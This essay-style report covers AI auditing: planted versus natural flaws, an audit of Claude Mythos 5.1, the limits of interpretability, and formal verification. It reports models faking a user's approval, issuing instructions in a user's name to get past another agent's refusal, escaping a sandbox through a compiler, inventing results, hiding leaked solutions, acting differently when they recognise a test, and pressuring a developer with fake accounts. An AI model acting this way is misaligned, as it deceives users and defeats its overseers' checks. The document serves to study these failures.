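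In their medical models, realism had no consistent effect. Models with racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their conversational skill. These are correlations, and the researchers don't claim that realism caused the differences.

Natural flaws might also be easier for black-box auditors to find than the flaws planted in AuditBench's models, because nobody has trained the model to deny them. A model that flatters people by accident may do it openly. A deliberately planted loyalty would be more like the flaws in AuditBench's hardest models, since whoever planted it would want to keep it hidden. The evidence that planted flaws are too easy to find is strongest for white-box tools, while in black-box audits they could be either easier or harder to find than natural ones.

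### Comparing planted and natural flaws in one blind test

To find out, researchers would need models with unintended faults, such as Qwen's false claims about running code, that users or large automated searches had already discovered. They would plant each fault in a similar model that lacked it, and adjust the training until both models showed it equally often. They would also include models in which an equally thorough search had found no such fault.

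Auditors who had never heard of these faults would then investigate all the models without knowing which group each model belonged to. They would have a fixed budget. Several teams with different kinds of access would examine each model, and one of them would have the training data but not the weights. Each team would submit one main conclusion, rather than ten unranked guesses, and give the probability that it was right. A team could also conclude that it had found nothing. The researchers would count false alarms as well as detections.

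Researchers would need more models to detect a smaller difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between AuditBench's easiest and hardest groups (51% and 22%), they would need about 40 planted and 40 natural flaws. For a gap between 50% and 35%, they would need about 170 of each. Each flaw should be different, because repeated audits of the same one would add much less information.

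The test would still cover only natural flaws that somebody had eventually found, which are probably easier to find than the rest. A supposedly sound model might also have an undiscovered flaw, so the researchers would have to investigate each apparent false alarm before counting it as a mistake. If auditors still found planted flaws much more often than natural ones, developers should treat success rates like AuditBench's as too optimistic. If the two rates were similar, planted flaws would be a reasonable substitute for natural ones of the kind people eventually notice.

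## What audits of leading models show and miss

Researchers can check an audit of a model organism against the flaw they planted, but nobody has a complete list of a commercial model's flaws. When its developer reports that an audit found little wrong, outsiders have to judge the result by how the auditors searched and by what others found later.

Anthropic described one such audit in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has the same weights but more safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking. The company ran thousands of simulated investigations, monitored internal use, reviewed the training and tried to read the model's activations.

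### Simulated investigations

The largest part of the audit was about 4,100 sessions in which another AI model investigated Mythos 5.1. Each session started from one of about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. The investigator could invent users and tool results, write part of the conversation as Mythos 5.1, or rewind and try something else. In the main sessions, it could also give Mythos 5.1 real tools on an isolated computer. A judge model then scored the behavior on several dozen dimensions, including fraud, flattery, and willingness to help with a coup or politically motivated surveillance.

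Anthropic used its previous model, Mythos 5, as the judge. The two investigators were Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards. One Claude model might be lenient toward another, so Anthropic tests for this by giving a model the same bad transcripts with different labels. Mythos 5.1 scored them about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written them, and it was the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. Mythos 5, the actual judge, therefore probably wasn't lenient in this way, but it might still have overlooked behavior that its own training had taught it to treat as normal.

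Overall, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits on its actions. But it was more willing than Opus 5, and about as willing as Mythos 5, to accept claims of authority it couldn't verify. A police system with this weakness might obey anyone who claimed to be a commander.

Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the judge scores every session on nearly every dimension, even when the subject never comes up. An average can also hide a rare, severe failure. If 4,099 sessions scored 1 and a single session scored 10, the average would be 1.002. The rule of three can't be used to turn the sessions into a failure rate for real use, because Anthropic chose the scenarios to be revealing and investigated many of them twice.

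Other tests in the audit made Mythos 5.1 look less honest. It was somewhat more honest than its predecessors in the simulated sessions but, as described earlier, less honest when a system prompt pressed it to make false claims. When Anthropic gave it coding tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files, 70% of the time it used a leaked solution without telling the user. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could have judged the model honest or dishonest, depending on the test.

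### The blind spots Anthropic lists

Anthropic names seven blind spots in the simulated sessions. Two are the gaps described earlier, very long tasks and work with other agents. The scenarios also aren't a sample of real use, and flaws in the simulated computers can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Most sessions are in English, so the audit underweights misbehavior that is more common in other languages. It doesn't examine whether a model becomes subtly misaligned after someone has tricked it out of its safeguards. It also includes too few impossible tasks, which sometimes lead models to look for a way out of their sandbox, the isolated environment they are supposed to stay in.

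Some of these gaps may not matter much for an ordinary office assistant. But most would apply at once to a police force in Thailand, which would use a model in Thai, for months at a time, in teams, and against people trying to trick it.

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the audit with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but noted that its list of blind spots omitted some, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterize behaviors that rare, which it called an inherent limitation of testing behavior. Skeptics make the same argument. If a model did something terrible in one session out of 100,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions would have a 4% chance of including it.

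### Monitoring and training records

Monitoring avoids the problem of artificial scenarios because it examines work that people gave the model. In less than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 getting around a restriction to finish a user's task. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it made up a quotation in which the user gave it. In another, a second agent working for Fable 5.1 refused to post a review without an order from the user, so Fable 5.1 started a new agent and gave it an instruction written in the user's name. A separate safeguard blocked that attempt.

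These cases are rare, but 0.01% of a million completions is 100, and the figure includes only cases the monitoring detected. They also matter for the common proposal that AI enforcers should need a person's approval before using force. That rule gives little protection if the system can write the approval itself, so approval would have to come through a channel the model can't alter. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging, openly malicious acts or long-term deception. This is encouraging, though long-term deception is the hardest of the three to detect.

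Anthropic has acknowledged that outside evaluators caught several hacking incidents that its own evaluations missed. In one, a partner was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox that let the model send code to an outside compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic considered this incident minor because neither model hid its actions or changed anything outside the test, but it said several of the others were more serious.

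The review of training was more successful. Anthropic noticed that some training exercises showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, then rewarded it for guessing one. The company built a new test from exercises without this fault. Every released Claude model it tested tried to guess a password in every run, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious hacking in about 20% of runs. Anthropic then examined all of its computer-use exercises and found that about half either rewarded hacking or left an easy opportunity for it.

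This flaw arose naturally, and the auditors found both the behavior and its cause, which supports giving auditors access to training data. But Anthropic removed the faulty exercises only from future training, so Mythos 5.1 kept the habit. Earlier models had it too, which suggests that previous audits either missed it or didn't lead to its removal. Anthropic explained that it had checked new exercises with older, weaker models, which couldn't find some of the loopholes.

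### Putting activations into words

Auditors often rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but training could make that reasoning less informative. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might only learn to stop mentioning them. An auditor who counted the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would see the same improvement either way.

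Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues described the natural language autoencoder in 2026. It is meant to provide evidence about a model that doesn't depend on what the model writes. One network turns the model's activation at one token into an explanation in ordinary English, and another tries to rebuild the activation's numbers from that explanation alone. Training favors explanations that make the rebuilding more accurate.

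Suppose the activation is (3, 4). If the second network rebuilds it as (2.8, 4.1) from one explanation, the squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If it rebuilds it as (0, 5) from another, the error is 3² + 1² = 10, so the first explanation preserved far more of the information.

An explanation can help rebuild an activation and still mislead a human reader. Training penalizes a false detail only if it makes the rebuilt activation less accurate, so some false details could survive. An explanation containing the word "deception" is therefore a hypothesis about the model, like the label on a steering vector. As with a probe, it may also describe information that the model never uses.

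Anthropic gave the tool to a Claude-based investigator, which read a transcript alongside the explanations and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from or went beyond what it had written. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

In one transcript, a user asked an early version of Mythos 5.1 to improve the computer opponent in a browser game. The model wrote two strategies and reported that the second had won decisively in its runs. It had not run either one, because the session had no tools for running code. At the words where the model reported the win, the explanations described it as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

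The auditors already knew the results were false, since the model couldn't have produced them. The explanations added evidence that the model had represented the results as false while presenting them as real, which would make this a lie rather than a mistake. The difference affects the remedy, because teaching a model more about programming won't stop it from lying. But one example can't show how often the tool is right. To find out, researchers could collect several hundred sessions, including half where the model really had run the code, and count how often the explanations described a genuine result as invented.

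In other transcripts, the model left out a warning that it internally treated as important, or broke what it internally represented as a rule and then described the action as routine. Sometimes it reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful when the explanations suggested that it had already decided. Anthropic had seen similar patterns in earlier models and didn't regard any of them as a sign of serious misalignment.

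The investigator worked on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Most of these transcripts, and all the activations, came from an early version of the model. The investigator was therefore mainly explaining misbehavior that Anthropic knew about. A secret loyalty might never produce a suspicious-looking transcript, so this procedure might never examine it.

### When a model recognizes the test

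In another simulated session, a user became heavily dependent on Mythos 5.1 over many imaginary months. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly suggesting that they turn to friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but at several points Anthropic's tool described the conversation as a graded exercise. The model did not consider in its written reasoning whether the situation was a role-play or a test until much later.

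If the explanations are accurate, a model can recognize that it is being tested long before it says so. Across the whole audit, Mythos 5.1 mentioned being tested about as often as earlier models did. That rate doesn't measure how often it recognized a test without mentioning it.

The danger to an audit is easiest to see in a formula. Let q be the share of test sessions that a model recognizes as tests, a its rate of misbehavior in those sessions, and b its rate when it thinks the situation is real. The audit will measure

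q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the sessions it thinks are real. The audit will measure a rate of 0.1%, or about 4 bad sessions in 4,100. If the model mistakes 5% of its real work for a test, the rate in use will be 0.95%, more than nine times as high. Running more test sessions would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but no closer to 0.95%.

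Awareness can also make a model behave worse. In some transcripts Anthropic examined, Mythos 5.1 complied with a request even though it apparently thought the situation was fake and that someone was testing whether it would refuse. In others, it took an unauthorized action after apparently concluding that the situation was fake. An audit with many such cases would overstate the danger. Auditors can't tell whether their result overstates or understates the danger unless they know q, a and b separately.

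A model may come to expect tests because it spends so much of its training being tested. Early in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, Mythos 5.1 referred to a grader in most of its long coding exercises, though the prompts hadn't mentioned one. In exercises about ethics and safety, it did so about 5% of the time at the end of training. Anthropic doesn't think the model was gaming the grader in most of these cases.

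One way to measure how awareness of being tested affects a model is to suppress that awareness and see whether the model's behavior changes. Anthropic tried this in the steering experiment on Mythos 5 described earlier, but some irrelevant vectors changed the model's behavior about as much as the testing-related ones. So if a model misbehaves more under steering, the experiment can't show whether it had been behaving well only because it was being tested or whether the steering simply disturbed it.

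Experiments on open models answer more clearly the easier question of whether a model can have this kind of disposition and still pass many tests. Kane and colleagues' models passed many tests and misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. But researchers had planted this behavior, and it remains unknown whether any leading model has acquired such a disposition by accident.

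METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had raised the problem before either Mythos audit. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the evidence that the model was aligned.

### Real incidents

Real incidents can be used to check the audits' conclusions. Anthropic's June audit found that Mythos 5 behaved roughly comparably to its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. The summary in the first version of the June card described the risk from misalignment as "low", and on June 25 Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the rest of the document.

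On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on the same model, Mythos 5, in a hacking exercise. The institute had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual hacking safeguards turned off and internet access deliberately turned on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. At one point it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

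With 43 runs, the true rate in this exercise could be from about 11% to 35%. Even the lower figure is alarming for a model whose developer rated the risk as very low. The conditions were unusual, so the June audit may have been right about everyday work, but it did not predict what the model would do in this exercise.

Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognized the evaluation. Better training would probably help in real use, while recognizing the test might not help at all. Repeating the exercise and getting the same result wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict it.

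Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four further cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts. It found that case only while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

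Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is good evidence about this kind of incident, but the search would miss misbehavior that doesn't involve the internet. Cases this rare are also easy to miss in a small audit. Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, so an audit of 4,100 sessions from the same collection would have had about an 8% chance of including even one.

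People disagree about what the cases show about the models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a public exchange between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin criticized a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the cases were best understood as a result of the faulty setup, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The setup clearly contributed, since the models had received false information. But that kind of explanation would do little to reassure a commander whose AI unit had attacked a real town because it thought it was in an exercise.

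After these incidents, Anthropic added scenarios to the Mythos 5.1 audit that test whether a model will do serious harm once it believes its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely to do such harm than Mythos 5 and about as likely as Opus 5. The new scenarios fill a gap that the incidents exposed, but they can't show how many similar gaps remain.

### Anthropic's risk rating and METR's review

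Anthropic published its next general assessment on August 14, covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low". Anthropic said it did so because the hacking incidents had made it less certain. It did not claim to have found a dangerous goal in any model.

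Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment which is both unknown and present in most situations is very unlikely. It gives four reasons for the second claim. In Anthropic's view, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely" on their own. Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment and the particular training these models received each make it only "somewhat unlikely".

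Four modest reasons to doubt that a model has severe hidden misalignment can add up to a strong one if they are independent. In an invented example, someone starts with a 20% probability of such misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each reason divides the odds by 3. All four reasons reduce the odds to 1 to 324, or about 0.3%. But if a kind of misalignment is invisible to audits, auditors would have missed it in earlier models too, and both experience with those models and the alignment assessment would look reassuring whether it existed or not. If only the other two reasons count, the odds are 1 to 36, or about 2.7%, which is about nine times as likely. The overlap is probably only partial, because experience with earlier models comes from their use as well as their audits.

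Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, and that some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were severely misaligned in most situations and no one knew. It also argues that deliberately engineered misalignment, which would presumably include a secret loyalty, poses a low risk.

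METR reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic shared with them but withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

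Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the assessment and did not directly examine the models or the monitoring. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that did not alter METR's conclusions.

Anthropic and METR thus gave the same rating for different reasons, and the difference matters for coercive roles. A model that can't do catastrophic damage is fairly safe whatever its dispositions, but only until it becomes more capable. A ruler who wanted to replace an army with AI would need the capabilities whose absence METR found reassuring. The case for trusting that AI would have to rest on its safeguards and the evidence of its alignment, which METR found to be the weakest parts of Anthropic's argument.

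## Whether better interpretability could supply a guarantee

METR and Anthropic both had to rate a model's risk without knowing what the audits had missed. Better tools would miss less, but a ruler could count on an AI enforcer's obedience only if they missed very little. Whether that is possible depends on why audits fail now. The tools may be immature, or they may have limits that better tools would share.

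### Amodei's target and where it stands

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei hoped that researchers would one day be able to scan a leading model, much as doctors use an MRI. The scan would be very likely to reveal many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would treat the problems they found and then scan again. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and he gave Anthropic the nearer goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

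Amodei's main evidence was the speed of recent progress. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and had begun to trace circuits, which are groups of features that carry out the steps of a computation. When researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could trace the model's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be only 3%.

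An auditor can't read a billion features, so later tools, such as the activation oracles in AuditBench, let auditors ask questions instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such oracles on about a million examples. To show the oracle an activation v, they added it to one of the oracle's own activations, h:

h' = h + |h| × v/|v|

Here |h| and |v| are the lengths of h and v, so the added part is always as long as h. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 2), the result is (3, 9). Steering uses the same arithmetic, but the purpose here is to give the oracle information.

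Some of the oracles' target models hinted at a secret word that they had learned never to say. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every white-box method, and on three of them they also matched or beat every black-box method. The oracles generally improved with more varied training data, much of which researchers can produce from ordinary text without labeling it, and this suggests they could improve further. But they often guessed wrong, and they weren't trained to express doubt. Natural language autoencoders, which also put activations into words, similarly produce false details.

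AI auditors are improving as well. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met, three months early, its goal of building an internal method that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as its hundreds of bug-bounty hunters combined. But a successful attack on a safeguard is fairly easy to recognize, unlike a hidden disposition.

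AI may also speed up interpretability research. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

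If interpretability research sped up as much as model progress has, it might take less time than Amodei's estimate of five to ten years. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and it is often unclear whether an explanation of a model is right, so interpretability could speed up less than the models it studies. If the doubled pace continued, models would improve as much in ten years as they would have in twenty at the old pace.

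"By 2027" could mean the start or end of that year, but as of early December 2026 the published evidence is well short of the target. In AuditBench, white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. Without a full list of a commercial model's problems, nobody could confirm that a tool had found most of them. Even meeting the target wouldn't guarantee obedience, because a tool that detected 90% of problems might miss the one that made an army refuse orders.

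Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly toward a full understanding of how models compute. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning. The need for this is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so auditors can learn less by reading what it writes. Fewer people at Anthropic are now pursuing full understanding, though the change doesn't show that it is impossible.

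### Nanda's doubts

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the idea is attractive because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda now thinks this argument applies a stricter standard to black-box methods than to interpretability. Models pack many concepts into the same activations, and the tools that separate them make errors. It is also extremely hard to show that a model contains no mechanism for deception, because a researcher who hasn't found one may have missed it.

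One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain something harmful. Others replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of models they cover. A part that looks understood might also contain something harmful, because thousands of rules that each make sense could combine in unexpected ways.

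Nanda's claim is narrower than the title suggests. It concerns systems far more intelligent than people, and "high reliability" means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He isn't very confident in the claim, because large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs that nobody can foresee now. For less advanced systems, he thinks interpretability is useful as one of several imperfect safeguards.

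Neel Nanda later told 80,000 Hours, in the interview *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model wasn't deceptive, and that he didn't expect anything else to do so. Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to the interview that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". But Nanda had also become enthusiastic about simple probes, and told 80,000 Hours that if developers got the early stages right, they could be fairly confident that a system wasn't sabotaging them. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described his team's move from reverse-engineering whole models to methods it could test on concrete safety tasks, though he had not become more hopeful about a guarantee.

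Simple methods have also rivaled complicated ones. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to find how one model's behavior differs from another's. In one, a language model read pairs of replies and grouped the differences. The other used a sparse autoencoder, and the two did about equally well. This is weaker evidence against interpretability than it sounds, because the autoencoder was attached to a separate model that read the replies, so neither method examined the internals of the models being compared.

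Both methods missed a planted assumption that the user was a woman, because it hardly ever affected the replies. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models from the same earlier study, with the same kind of planted assumptions. One oracle identified the user's supposed gender correctly 91% of the time, and a version with a different training setting did so 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The activations therefore contained information that was missing from the replies. But Karvonen and colleagues knew to ask about gender, and an auditor who didn't suspect the assumption might never ask.

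Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, made a more direct comparison. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that each used one to four of ten available facts. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model had learned to explain its rule honestly, reading the explanation worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the best white-box methods, which calculate how much each fact influences the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

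Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any tool could help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

I is the information the tool adds about the model's decision, beyond what the auditor could already learn from the examples and explanations. A fair yes-or-no choice contains about 0.69 units of information. A tool that adds 0.005 units can't raise accuracy by more than 5 points, and a tool that adds none can't raise it at all.

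An automated search for better methods ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours and found only modest improvements. This may reflect a real limit, but 25 hours on small models can't show what ten years of research would achieve. Laboratory tests may also undervalue white-box tools. As a commenter on Nanda's essay pointed out, companies put much more effort into making commercial models sound friendly than researchers put into disguising model organisms. A commercial model's replies could therefore be less revealing, making its internals more useful by comparison.

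### Limits that better tools might share

Auditors have no complete list of a model's naturally arising dispositions to check their findings against, and a better tool wouldn't supply one. They can estimate how many flaws they have missed by having two teams audit the same model. If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. If both teams' tools miss the same kind of flaw, the estimate will be too low, and the auditors won't be able to tell from the counts.

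Explanations can also be wrong even after careful testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts to explain how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team proposed an explanation in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. Better tools helped, since each explanation improved on the last, but a guarantee would require knowing that the latest explanation was the final one. Researchers also often study a simplified copy of a model that gives similar outputs. The original may produce those outputs in a different way, so it could contain a mechanism for deception even if the copy doesn't.

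The speed at which models change looks more like a practical problem. Training an activation oracle for a 70-billion-weight model took 90 hours on one graphics processor, so developers could easily make a new one for every release. Checking that it worked would take longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure, so auditors may not know what a new model can do. A government could stop updating its AI enforcers and study one version for years, as aviation regulators do with an aircraft design. But the government's opponents would keep getting better AI and have years to look for that version's weaknesses.

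Models might also adapt to the tools. Barez and colleagues warn that a capable model could learn to spread information across its components in ways that are hard to analyze. Better tools would then increase the pressure on models to evade analysis, and this cycle would have no obvious end.

Even a complete and correct explanation of a network wouldn't remove the difficulty of an open-ended environment. Researchers already know every weight in an open model and can calculate its response to any input, but they can't try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. An explanation can cover a vast number of inputs at once if the model follows a simple rule, as a calculator does when it multiplies, but nobody has shown that obedience in a language model works this way. An agent's behavior also depends on its notes, its tools and other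 agents, which an explanation of the model alone would leave out. Developers could reduce the problem by restricting what the system sees and does, but that would also restrict the jobs it could take over.

### What a proof can cover

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated condition for every permitted input. It is the closest thing in computing to a guarantee, and engineers can do it for some neural networks.

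Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a network's output never exceeds 1.5. The network takes an input x between 0 and 1, has two internal units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 1 − x), and outputs a + b. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation that bounds them separately shows only that the output is at most 2. A more careful calculation uses the fact that b falls as a rises. Since a = x and b = 1 − x throughout this range, the output is always 1, which proves the bound.

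Careful methods like this divide the problem into cases, depending on which units are switched on. Two units give at most 4 cases, but 300 units could give 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Software can often rule out huge numbers of cases at once. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. Each of its networks had 300 units and five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. The researchers also proved that verifying networks of this type is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Later programs have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, far fewer than the 70 billion in the larger AuditBench models. These programs usually prove that tiny changes to a picture won't change its label.

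Faster computers and AI that is good at finding proofs could narrow that difference. But an engineer would still have to define what to prove by turning obedience into a precise condition, perhaps that the model carries out every lawful order from a legitimate commander. A model receives only tokens, and an impostor can send the same tokens as the commander, so no condition on the tokens alone can distinguish them. Deciding whether an order is lawful may take a judge. If a second neural network decides instead, the proof shows only that the two networks agree. Whether the model has carried out the order depends on events outside it, such as whether a door is locked.

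Engineers can prove more about the ordinary software around a model than about the model itself. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, matched its specification. Engineers could also prove that a small program keeps a weapon locked unless an order carries a valid digital signature. The lock would prevent many unauthorized shots, though not ones ordered by someone who had stolen the key. But a ruler who wants an obedient AI enforcer also needs it to act on valid orders, and the lock couldn't make it do that or choose the right target.

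### Higher reliability, a measured failure rate, and proof

People who ask whether interpretability can make AI dependable may mean different things. Making a model fail less often is the most modest goal and the easiest to foresee reaching. Amodei, Nanda and Lindsey expect interpretability to help with this. Barez and colleagues think interpretability will probably remain indispensable in the near term, but only as one safeguard among several.

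How much a white-box tool adds depends on whether it catches the flaws that other methods miss. Suppose black-box audits miss 10% of flaws and white-box audits miss 20%. If p and q are these rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share that both miss is

p × q + ρ × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

If a black-box audit misses 10% of problems and an interpretability audit misses 20%, both will miss the same 2% of problems when their misses are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 8%, which is hardly better than the black-box audit alone. Nanda hopes that interpretability will make different mistakes from other methods, but researchers have not yet measured how different those mistakes are on a leading model.

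A measured failure rate is more demanding, because it requires a number with a margin of error for a stated kind of work. Developers could foreseeably measure one for routine tasks such as sorting reports, where they can check a random sample of real cases. Interpretability could help by identifying tests that the model had recognized as tests, so that researchers could analyze those separately. Developers are much less likely to get a rate for an order as rare as one to fire on a crowd. Anthropic relied on judgment rather than a measured rate when it called severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely".

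Proofs are foreseeable for small networks under precisely specified conditions, and for software that limits what a model can do. None of the researchers discussed here forecasts a proof that a large model will obey. Even the scan Amodei imagines would only have a high probability of finding problems, so a ruler who demanded a guarantee would not get one even if Amodei's forecast came true.

### A blind audit repeated after two years

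A single audit can't show whether its failures come from immature tools or lasting limits, because both produce the same low score. Researchers would have to repeat the audit as the tools improved. An independent body could train 200 models with hidden flaws, half based on leading models from 2026 and half on leading models from 2028, and mix in models without flaws. Until the end, it would keep secret which models were flawed. Before starting, it would publish the budget, the scoring rules, and the predictions of optimists and skeptics.

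Auditors would examine the 2026 models with 2026 tools, then return two years later with new tools and examine both groups. They would also try the old tools on the new models. The results might look like one of these invented cases:

| Tools and explanation | Flaws found in 2026 models | Flaws found in 2028 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 tools | 40% | 20% |
| 2028 tools, if immaturity was the main problem | 80% | 80% |
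| 2028 tools, if models change as fast as tools | 80% | 40% |
| 2028 tools, if the tools share a lasting limit | 45% | 25% |

With 100 flaws in each group, the margin of error would be about 10 points, small enough to separate these outcomes. As in the test proposed earlier for natural flaws, teams would have equal budgets but different kinds of access, so that researchers could tell whether improvements came from reading the model's internals or from asking better questions. Auditors would have to predict how each model would act in situations they hadn't seen, as in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, and would get no credit for a plausible explanation that predicted nothing.

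To include natural flaws, auditors would also write sealed reports on commercial models in 2026, giving a probability that each possible flaw was absent. Two years of public use would then reveal some of the flaws the models already had, and researchers could count how many the reports had mentioned. If auditors were 95% sure in 200 cases, about ten of those flaws should turn up, and 40 would mean the auditors had been far too confident.

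The flaws that every team missed in both years would be the most informative. If they had nothing in common, more effort might find them. If most appeared only in rare situations, or only when a model assigned almost no probability to being tested, that would be evidence of a lasting limit. Even if auditors in 2028 found all 200 planted flaws, they could still miss up to 1.5% of similar flaws, according to the rule of three.
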